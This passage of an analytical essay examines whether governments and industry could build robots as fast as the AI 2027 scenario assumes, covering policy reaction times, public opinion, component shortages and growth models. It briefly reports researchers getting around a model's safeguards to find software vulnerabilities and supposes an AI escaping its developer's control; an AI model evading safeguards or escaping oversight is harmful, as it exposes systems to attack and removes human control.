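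This history supports Aschenbrenner's view that scientific agreement comes before government action. It also suggests that only a few people need to agree.

### From shock to law

The table gives the time from each shock to the main government response, and whether people could see the threat, knew who was behind it and agreed on what to do.

| Shock | Response | Time | Visible threat | Clear author | Agreed remedy |
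|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, October 1939 | Full-scale bomb project | 26 months | No | Germany, suspected | No |
| German attack on France, May 1940 | Large defense budget | About 1 month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Peacetime draft | 4 months | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Declaration of war | 1 day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Law creating NASA | 10 months | Yes | Yes | No |
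| September 11, 2001 | $40 billion and authority to use force | 7 days | Yes | Within days | Yes |
| | Department of Homeland Security | 14 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covid emergency, March 2020 | $2.2 trillion relief law | 2 weeks | Yes | No | Yes |

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is the case that fits the Pearl Harbor argument least well. Anyone with a radio could pick up its signal, and the Soviet Union proudly claimed it. Yet President Eisenhower thought the alarm was excessive, and politicians disagreed about whether the country needed more missiles, a civilian space agency or better science teaching. Congress eventually funded some of each, including about $1 billion for education over four years. The much larger Moon program came only after a new president took office and the Soviet Union put the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961. NASA's budget peaked in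 1966, almost nine years after Sputnik.

After September 11, Congress approved money and military force within a week because the government already had an army to send. Congress took until November 2002 to pass the law creating the Department of Homeland Security, because the plan involved moving 22 agencies and members argued about the employees' rights.

The Covid relief law passed the Senate 96–0, but the agreement did not last. In May 2020 the House passed another bill worth about $3 trillion, which the Senate never took up, and the next large relief law did not come until the end of December. The two-week lag is measured from President Trump's emergency declaration, and the lag from the first confirmed American case was more than nine weeks.

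Agreement on the remedy seems to have mattered most. Covid led to trillions of dollars in spending within two weeks without an enemy to rally against, while Sputnik led to ten months of argument despite an obvious one. These famous cases were chosen partly because governments did respond, so they probably make shocks look more effective than they usually are. They also favor familiar responses, such as declaring war or sending out checks. A network of zones run by AI would be new, and even members of Congress who wanted to beat China might disagree about where to put the zones, who should own them and whether to let AI run them.

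### The first AI shocks

AI has already produced some alarming demonstrations. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. On 2 June the government issued an executive order on AI innovation and security that, among other things, set up a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software flaws.

The government's next response took three days. Anthropic released two related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, and the government placed export controls on both on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, and because Anthropic couldn't check its users'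 nationality, it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic says its later tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter to block the method, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted them after a national security review.

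The episode is strong evidence that the executive branch can act on AI within days, without a new law and before the facts are settled. It is weaker evidence that the government could mobilize industry. Officials restricted a model by giving one company an order it could obey at once, but building factories would require thousands of companies to sign contracts, hire workers and find parts.

In the autumn, the threat moved from demonstrations to real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, but said the methods were familiar and good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The attacks came from many different people, often using cheap models that anyone could download. The obvious remedy was better security, so the attacks gave states no reason to build robot factories.

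The main response in Washington that autumn was to coordinate. On 29 September AI executives met Trump and signed a voluntary accord on stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Its job is to keep the United States ahead in AI and to deal with companies, consumers, religious groups and infrastructure operators. A body like this could run a mobilization later, but the announcement gave it no money or power over industry.

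Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the scenarios, zones are created after a frightened White House suddenly grasps what is happening, which is less likely while he is in office. Zones are still possible, because a president who doubts the danger might still want to win a race.

### Proposals for a national AGI project

Several groups have asked for something closer to a mobilization. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes this recommendation as a sign of growing interest. The nearest equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but it mainly directs the Energy Department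 to connect national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI can speed up scientific research. The mission's funding depends on Congress.

The Special Competitive Studies Project is a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its January 2025 memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposes several competing "moonshot" programs instead of one, along with a national infrastructure bank. One moonshot would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits would come quickly. A general would be in charge, as in Operation Warp Speed.

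In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye also took Warp Speed as his model. He argued that the government should set goals, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies. He was certain that within a year this would produce AI able to do ten years of AI research in one. He cited a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who doubted that the government could run AI development directly, because the talent is in private companies.

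Beall wants the government to prepare for nationalization in case private AGI threatens the constitutional order. He also wants a treaty with China, because he thinks neither country can yet build advanced AI that it can reliably control. The two plans would push industry in opposite directions. If the people who take AGI most seriously can't settle on one remedy, a frightened Congress might not either.

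These proposals are much more about research, computing power and security than about factories. Going from an AGI project to producing a million robots a month would need a separate political decision. *AI 2027* gives a military race as a reason for that decision, but in most of the proposals the race is to build the AI itself.

### Polls, datacenters and the midterms

Americans are closer to agreeing that AI should slow down than that anyone should build faster. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly. In another September poll, half of voters said the same (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*), so the exact share depends on whom pollsters ask and how.

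ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports similar results from October:

- 57% thought AI was bad for society, and 42% thought it was good.
- About two-thirds opposed building new datacenters in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities.
- 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.
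- 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

Nearly three-quarters of Americans therefore already expect something like Aschenbrenner's hacking demonstration. Alongside this fear, Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found support for tighter rules on both AI and datacenters, and distrust of large technology companies in both parties. Fear of China could weaken support for regulation, but Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans differ on how much priority the government should give to competition with other countries.

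In November, the side opposing datacenter development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% of people voted mainly because of AI, the lowest share for any issue. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and when he asked which industries they should crack down on, people put AI companies and datacenters alongside health insurers and drug companies.

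Given this combination, few voters would punish a decision about AI that didn't affect them directly, so a president could probably announce zones without losing an election over it. The difficulty would come at the sites, where a few thousand determined opponents can defeat a project that most of the country barely notices. A robot factory might be easier to accept than a datacenter because it would offer more permanent jobs, unless the robots were going to replace local workers. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that voters weren't angry about any one use of AI but felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control. A crash program to build robots would do little to reassure them.

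Congress can still agree to speed up building when the subject isn't AI. The permitting law that Trump signed in December 2026 had support from both parties, and members could defend it as a way to lower energy bills. A government that wanted zones might do better to present them as jobs or defense policy than as AI policy, but it would have to keep that description believable once the robots appeared.

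### Could a president act without broad consent?

Mobilization may not require broad agreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a backlash. By July 2027 in their story, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. The White House knows AI is unpopular but believes that slowing down would mean losing to China. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and continues the race. In the race ending, China later offers major concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but the President refuses.

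The bomb project gives some historical support to the idea that a government can mobilize without broad agreement in Congress. Roosevelt's government spent about $2 billion on it and built whole towns for its workers while hiding its purpose from almost everyone in Congress. Officials drew on general military funds and told a few House leaders the truth only in February 1944. The 2026 export controls show that a modern president can also act alone. Much of the money for the zones in *AI 2027* comes from private investors, who don't need a vote in Congress.

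An industrial mobilization would be harder to keep secret than the atomic bomb was. The bomb took less than 1% of American war spending, so its funding could be hidden in a budget that Congress had already approved for a war nearly everyone supported. Zones that employ many displaced workers and take over car plants would be on the news within a day. Aschenbrenner himself thinks Congress would have to take part, partly because of the trillions of dollars involved. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that centralizing AI development under the Defense Production Act would be contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

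Competition might also weaken opposition over time. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories and their profits would move to a neighboring state. The same would happen between countries, so a lasting ban would need nearly every government to cooperate. This is a good reason to expect that some government would eventually allow the buildout, but it gives little reason to expect this within months. Binder treats a delay of a few years as trivial, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but a delay that long would rule out the timetable in *AI 2027*.

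A president would probably use that freedom differently depending on the kind of shock. If an American company's AI escaped its control or helped someone start an epidemic, the natural first response would be to shut systems down, as the government did with Fable 5. If Chinese weapons designed by AI suddenly appeared off Taiwan, the threat would be visible, it would be clear who was responsible, and the remedy would be familiar. That situation would resemble June 1940, and money for factories might follow within a month.

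### How Beijing would decide

Fewer people would have to agree in China. The Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of leaders under Xi Jinping, settles the most important questions in private. Party commissions led by Xi or his close colleagues, including one for science and technology created in 2023, prepare many of the decisions. Outsiders usually learn of a decision only when officials announce it, so they can rarely measure how long it took.

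Covid offers the clearest view of how China's government responds to a crisis. By the Party's own later account, Xi gave instructions about the outbreak on 7 January 2020. Local officials then played it down, and the government did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. Three days later it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The end of the zero-Covid policy was just as abrupt. Beijing defended its lockdowns for most of 2022 at great economic cost. It then dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December, less than two weeks after protests spread across several cities, and hospitals had little time to prepare.

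China's leaders can therefore reverse a policy within days once they want to, but they may keep the old one for a long time first. Subordinates also have reasons to keep bad news from them, and an AI company that feared a state takeover might play down what its models could do.

Beijing has moved at a more ordinary pace on AI. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go, and many people called it China's Sputnik moment. China published a national AI plan two months later, but officials had begun work on it well before the match. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should become self-reliant in AI by using its "whole-nation system", the state's ability to concentrate resources on one goal. The subsidies and local competition that followed look like earlier Chinese industrial policy rather than wartime command.

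China's leaders might also restrict AI first. Within five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Chinese regulators had drafted rules requiring similar services to reflect "core socialist values". The final rules took effect in August 2023. A model that could organize protests or put tens of millions of people out of work would threaten the Party directly, and Xi could weigh that threat against the risk of falling behind the United States without waiting for public opinion.

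## Engineering estimates: factories, skilled workers, machine tools and parts

Once Xi or an American president had decided to build robots, companies would still need floor space, workers and millions of precision parts. The most detailed estimate of how quickly they could get them comes from Denain and Rivière's April 2026 report for Epoch AI. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so demand is nearly unlimited and companies can spend whatever they need. They assume that human engineers and managers, rather than superintelligent AI, still run the factories. They mostly set aside robots building more robots, which would matter only after companies had deployed a great many. Their figures therefore estimate the pace under human management, which the AIs in *AI 2027* would have to exceed.

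### Growth before and after a shock

Robot making is really several industries at different stages.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one because buyers already use quadrupeds for inspection and security. The cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

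The paper estimates the effect of a sudden rise in demand by comparing annual production multipliers before and after six earlier shocks. The last column shows the multiplier after each shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
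| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

They take annual multipliers of 1.4 to 2.2 as the useful range, which excludes rubber (above it) and drones (below it). The shell figure looks too high, since American shell output grew by a factor of only about 1.26 a year between early 2022 and March 2026.

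If the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year and output is doubling every nine months, it would raise annual growth from 2.5-fold to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth gives roughly the 10 to 30 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière project from history alone. They then check whether anyone could build the factories and parts in time.

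### How long does a factory take?

A new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. That includes putting up the building, installing and testing precision equipment, developing the production process and training people to run it. Denain and Rivière put a complete refit of an American car plant at six to ten months.

Their example is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Ford's actual schedule is slower. The plant's last working day was 17 December 2025, according to InsideEVs, and by February 2026 crews had stripped it to an empty shell. In *Ford Fathom on Track*, an August article for Ford, Newcomb (2026) expected the first prototypes with production parts in the first quarter of 2027 and trucks for customers later that year. That is 12 to 15 months from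 shutdown to prototypes. Planning started earlier, since the Commonwealth of Kentucky (2025) announced the $1.9 billion investment four months before the shutdown. The refit is unusually ambitious because Ford is also replacing its single assembly line with three parallel ones, but a switch to making robots would be at least as large a change.

Tesla is moving faster in Fremont, California, where it is converting a car line to build its Optimus humanoid robot. EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026) reports that the last of those cars came off the line on 9 May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Elon Musk planned to start making robots there in late July or August, 11 to 16 weeks after the last cars. That is close to the three-month timeline for the zones in *AI 2027*.

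The Fremont schedule depended on early preparation. Tesla had announced the change in January, and it bought part of the new line from Germany, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press. Musk warned that output would start slowly because Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. In a January post on X, reported by Fortune (2026), he had written that production ramps up more slowly the more new parts and steps a product has.

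On a mid-2026 investor call transcribed by AllMind, Musk said that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to develop suppliers or make the parts itself. Tesla eventually aims to build a million robots a year at Fremont. Building the million a month in *AI 2027* would take twelve such lines at full output.

A fivefold speed-up would cut a refit from 6–10 months to about 5–9 weeks. Tesla needed 46 days, nearly seven weeks, just to strip out the old car line, according to ClubAlfa.

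Small robot makers can still grow very quickly. According to CNMRA, the American company Figure AI reported going from one humanoid a day to one an hour in 120 days. The company expected to make about 55 a week, so the real increase was closer to eight- or elevenfold than to the 24-fold those rates imply. Output still doubled every five or six weeks, from a very low base.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space. The whole American car industry occupies about that much, at the density they give for car plants. They expect that building the factories would take 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them may be far too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its 70,000-square-foot RoboFab plant, and at the same ratio 110 million square feet would need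 nearly 800,000. Larger plants need fewer workers per robot, but they would have to be more than six times as efficient to need only 120,000.

### Finding the binding constraint

A bill of materials lists every part in a product and how many of each it needs. Anyone with that list and world production figures can look for the binding constraint:

1. Find how many of one part the world makes in a year.
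2. Divide by the number in each robot. The answer is the most robots that supply could support.
3. Do the same for every other part.
4. Take the lowest answer. That part sets the limit, unless factories or workers run out first.

For humanoids, the lowest answer comes from reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, a type common in elbows, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs four:

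2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Planetary reducers, which carry heavier loads in joints such as the thighs, give the same limit, because the world makes about 3 million and each robot needs six. That limit is about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids. The last column of the table below shows how far each supply would have to grow if the million robots a month in *AI 2027* were all humanoids.

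| Part | Humanoids a year from present supply | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 5-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
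| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold |

Ending the shortage of planetary and cycloidal reducers would only double maximum robot production, because strain wave reducers, the compact type used in wrists and fingers, would then run short. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold rise in robot production would not exhaust the supply.

These ceilings assume that robot makers get the entire world supply, so the real ceilings are lower. Different robots also compete for the same parts. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that each quadruped uses four planetary reducers. By the end of 2027, the 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds they project would need 3.2 million reducers a year, slightly more than the world makes now. Suppliers would therefore have to expand even without a shock. Their current plans should at least double output by 2028, which would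 be enough to meet that demand.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot components, because there is no standard bill of materials and the supply-chain data are poor. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple, and the ceiling would fall to about 170,000. Simple grippers would raise the ceiling, and better software already lets some robots do precise work with them. Very capable AI might save a lot of time in redesigning robots around plentiful parts.

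Reducers are also easier to scale than chips, because they need accuracy to within micrometers but not clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### Output by the end of 2030

Putting factories and parts together, they give these annual production rates for the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

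| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Possible, but hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the historical projection because companies would spend most of 2028 building capacity. Two years of growth at the same multipliers, instead of three, gives 2.5 to 6 million humanoids, so the delay accounts for much of the difference.

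In the middle column, humanoids and quadrupeds together reach 13 to 25 million a year. If the robot target in *AI 2027* includes both, industry could pass 12 million a year within three years under ordinary human management. A fivefold speed-up would cut this to about seven months, which falls between the five months in the scenario's slowdown ending and the twelve in its race ending. The target is consistent with such a speed-up, but only if it applies to every stage, including the slowest supplier.

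### Gas turbines and transformers

Robot factories, and especially the datacenters directing them, would need electricity. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by July 2026 GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Fifteen months earlier, *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (Energy Connects, 2025) reported that newly ordered turbines would arrive in 2028.

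Most of that wait is time spent in the queue. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova expected its output to reach a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter. At that rate, a queue of 116 GW would take almost six years to clear. The company plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, which would raise its output by half in about four years. In November, ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reported that the company expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

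Buyers can't avoid the wait by switching to another large manufacturer. Jaffe (2026) puts the backlog at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Mitsubishi Power's delivery times have reached five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A priority rating would only move a government project ahead of utilities replacing old power stations.

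Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, blames the turbine shortage on a lack of castings, factory space and skilled workers. He warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could reduce quality and shorten component life, since advanced casting and heat-resistant coatings require deep expertise. Smaller turbines are an alternative, but they take 18 to 36 months.

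Large transformers, which change the voltage between power plants, the grid and big customers, are nearly as slow. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) puts the usual wait at well over two years, and at three to four years for some specialized units. Before the pandemic, the usual wait was 7 to 14 months. Making a transformer has presumably not become much slower, so perhaps half of today's wait is again spent queueing, and a government that jumped the queue would still wait most of a year. Power Magazine reports an estimated 30% shortfall in American supply in 2025. Switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects circuits, had an average lead time of 44 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

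### Machine tools, chips and magnets

Making more reducers and screws requires more machine tools, which were also the worst shortage in American rearmament in 1940 and 1941. China makes about a third of the world's machine tools by value, and the United States makes about a tenth. Germany and Japan make many of the most precise ones, along with the electronic controllers that guide them. A standard lathe or milling machine may arrive within weeks, but a custom grinding machine for precision gears can take a year or more.

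China could therefore equip ordinary workshops faster, while the United States could probably count on German and Japanese suppliers, whose machines China might be unable to buy in a crisis. Neither country could expand precision gear production very far without those suppliers or years of work on replacements.

A robot needs many ordinary chips for its motors and sensors, and usually a more advanced processor to run its AI. An advanced chip takes about three months to make in an existing plant, but a new plant takes years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there at the end of 2024. American companies design most of the best AI chips but still rely mainly on Taiwan to make them. China has plenty of capacity for ordinary chips, so its shortage would be in advanced processors.

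China's strongest advantage is in magnets. By most estimates, a humanoid contains one to four kilograms of rare-earth magnets, so building 12 million a year would take 12,000 to 48,000 tons. The world makes roughly 250,000 tons a year, almost all of it in China. Chinese robot makers could get enough by outbidding other customers, but American robot makers would need Beijing's permission or new magnet plants. After China began requiring export licenses for some magnets in April 2025, Musk said the change had affected Optimus, and Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

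### Electricians, welders and toolmakers

An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, mostly as a paid apprentice. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, and datacenters, new factories and the grid all compete for them. A beginner can learn to make one kind of weld in weeks or months, but welding high-pressure pipes takes much longer to master.

Toolmakers may be the hardest to replace. They make the dies, molds and fixtures that shape and hold each part. This work delayed Ford's bombers at Willow Run. The United States has fewer than 60,000 toolmakers, less than half as many as in 2000, and their apprenticeships last four or five years. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in 2017 that American tooling engineers might not fill a room, while China's could fill several football fields.

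China has around 100 million manufacturing workers, compared with about 13 million in the United States. It has shortages too. In 2017 its government forecast that ten priority industries would be short of almost 30 million skilled workers by 2025. But a Chinese robot maker could usually find experienced toolmakers nearby, while an American one might have to wait for them or buy its tooling abroad.

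AI coaching of the kind *AI 2027* describes could let beginners do much of an electrician's routine work, with a qualified person checking it. States would have to relax their licensing rules, and mistakes with high voltage can kill people or destroy equipment that takes years to replace.

### How quickly have past shortages eased?

Training has sometimes gone much faster than the usual apprenticeship. In 1940 the United States was short of lens grinders to make gunsights and other military optics, and training one normally took years. A government program cut this to a few months by giving beginners the routine steps and leaving the hardest to experts. AI instructors could use the same method in many trades at once.

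Some shortages ended because buyers found ways to use less. In 2010 China cut rare-earth exports to Japan and prices soared. Prices fell sharply within about two years, partly because manufacturers had redesigned products to need less of the scarcest metals. Finding new supply took longer, and a decade later Japan still bought more than half of its rare earths from China.

The car industry's chip shortage began in late 2020 and lasted until about 2023. Tesla lost less production than many rivals in 2021, partly because its engineers rewrote software to run on whatever chips they could buy. AI could probably do that kind of work in days.

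Panic buying can also exaggerate a shortage. American utilities stockpiled small pole-top transformers through 2022 and 2023. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that once utilities had enough, orders fell and waiting times began to ease. Waits for large transformers have not eased. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that the average rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, and that utilities can't easily stockpile these units because manufacturers build them for a particular site.

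## Growth models: how much faster could AI-directed industry build?

Denain and Rivière assumed that people would still run the factories. Those who argue that industry could move faster after AGI than history suggests start by dropping that assumption. Every past mobilization depended on human workers, and a country can't manufacture more of them, so there was little point in building factories faster than it could staff them. If AI could manage production and robots could do the manual work, industry could make its own workforce and put most of its output into further growth.

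Growth theory supports the argument if automation is complete. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the field, finds that growth would rise sharply once machines could copy themselves. It is harder to say how soon the rise would begin.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a rough note by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras, as in *AI 2027*. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, extremely small machines build almost anything.

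Forethought estimates how much the first stage would raise physical output by multiplying three gains:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The manual workforce could double as AI takes over office jobs. Forethought gives no date for the tenfold gain, and expects its arrival to depend on regulation and how well people adapt.

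The factor of three for better-run firms looks too high. A firm may produce more per worker because it owns better machines, which advice over a phone can't supply. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses a measure that counts machines and materials as well as labor. On that measure, a plant in the top tenth makes at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of such differences to management, research and other things that AI could provide. Providing these would raise output in a typical manufacturing industry by about 12%, rather than the 200% implied by a factor of three. Doubling the workforce would also leave half as many machines per worker, although extra shifts could partly make up for this.

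For the second stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long robots would take to double in number. The first compares the value of factories and equipment with the value of what they produce in a year. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times faster, which gives a doubling time of six months to a year.

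The second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year and repay a $100,000 price in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, which cost more to build quickly, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves this because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. Both methods give about a year or less, though the note's appendix ends with a vaguer range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

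*AI 2027* makes a similar estimate by weight. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons. But this estimate leaves out the steel mills and parts factories that supply the plant, which a self-sufficient robot economy would also have to copy. Forethought's first method is better because it counts only the value that manufacturers add to what they buy.

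Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. This acceleration would come too late to help meet a target due in the first year.

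### Binder's calculation from US industry data

Binder based his August 2026 estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He used the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The calculation works like this:

1. For each industry, find the materials it uses, the buildings and machines it needs, and how quickly they wear out.
2. Replace its workers with robots and computing power, and add these to its costs.
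3. Assume that people consume nothing, so that all output goes back into production.
4. Find the fastest growth rate at which every industry still gets all the inputs it needs.

If the economy made only one product, the answer would be:

growth rate = (1 − materials − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital needed

All the quantities are per dollar of annual output. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.

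Plants and equipment limit growth much more than the robots themselves do. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. The table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times in months, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Factories never stop |
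|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Average delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for buildings | 14 | 9 |
| Ordinary consumption (illustrative) | 26 | 15 |

None of this assumes new technology beyond the automation itself. In the third part of the series, Binder lets factories switch to methods better suited to cheap robot labor, such as using simpler equipment that wears out sooner, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Some of the inputs are guesses. Binder used the AI model Claude's estimates of how far each type of equipment could be simplified, which aren't based on measurements.

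These doubling times apply to an economy that has already been reorganized for growth. Machinery is now about 1% of American output and would have to reach 17%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, starting from full automation. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy takes much longer because power plants need a lot of capital. If the country invests half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years.

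Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year. At *AI 2027*'s rate of a million a month, the world would add that many in 20 months. Binder's model starts more slowly than the scenario, even though he is one of the strongest advocates of the industrial explosion. His model leaves out the better robot designs that superintelligence would bring. But robots are such a small part of its economy that better designs would help much more if they also reduced the need for steel and power plants.

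Binder also tested the effect of reusing existing buildings and machines. This brought the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most, because most existing buildings and machines are already in use or, like houses, unsuitable for industry. Converting existing factories could still matter a great deal for building the first few million robots, which would take only a small part of the country's factories.

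Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That description is fair, because Binder assumes full automation and heavy investment and then calculates how fast the economy could grow.

### Converting the world's car factories

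Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates what existing car factories could produce. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kg each. Todd assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that factories would be half as efficient at making robots, by weight:

90 million × 1,500 kg ÷ 80 kg × 50% ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and thinks the factories could perhaps reach that in under five years. If they couldn't be converted, he thinks it would probably take much longer. Tesla more than doubled its car output in many individual years, but even if robot output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion.

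Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Todd's figures imply about nine robots in place of each car by weight, but a robot has many more precise joints. Denain and Rivière find that a robot factory would make about as many robots as a car factory with the same floor space makes cars. That would reduce Todd's total to around 80 million a year, which is still almost seven times the target in *AI 2027*, so there would be enough factory space to meet that target. Present supplies of precision gearboxes, however, would run out at about half a million humanoids.

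Kokotajlo replied to Todd with what he called wild guesses. He thought human managers working with wartime urgency could increase robot output tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He thought the same growth would take about one year with superintelligence in charge. An AI might need a week to plan how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and six months to carry out the plan.

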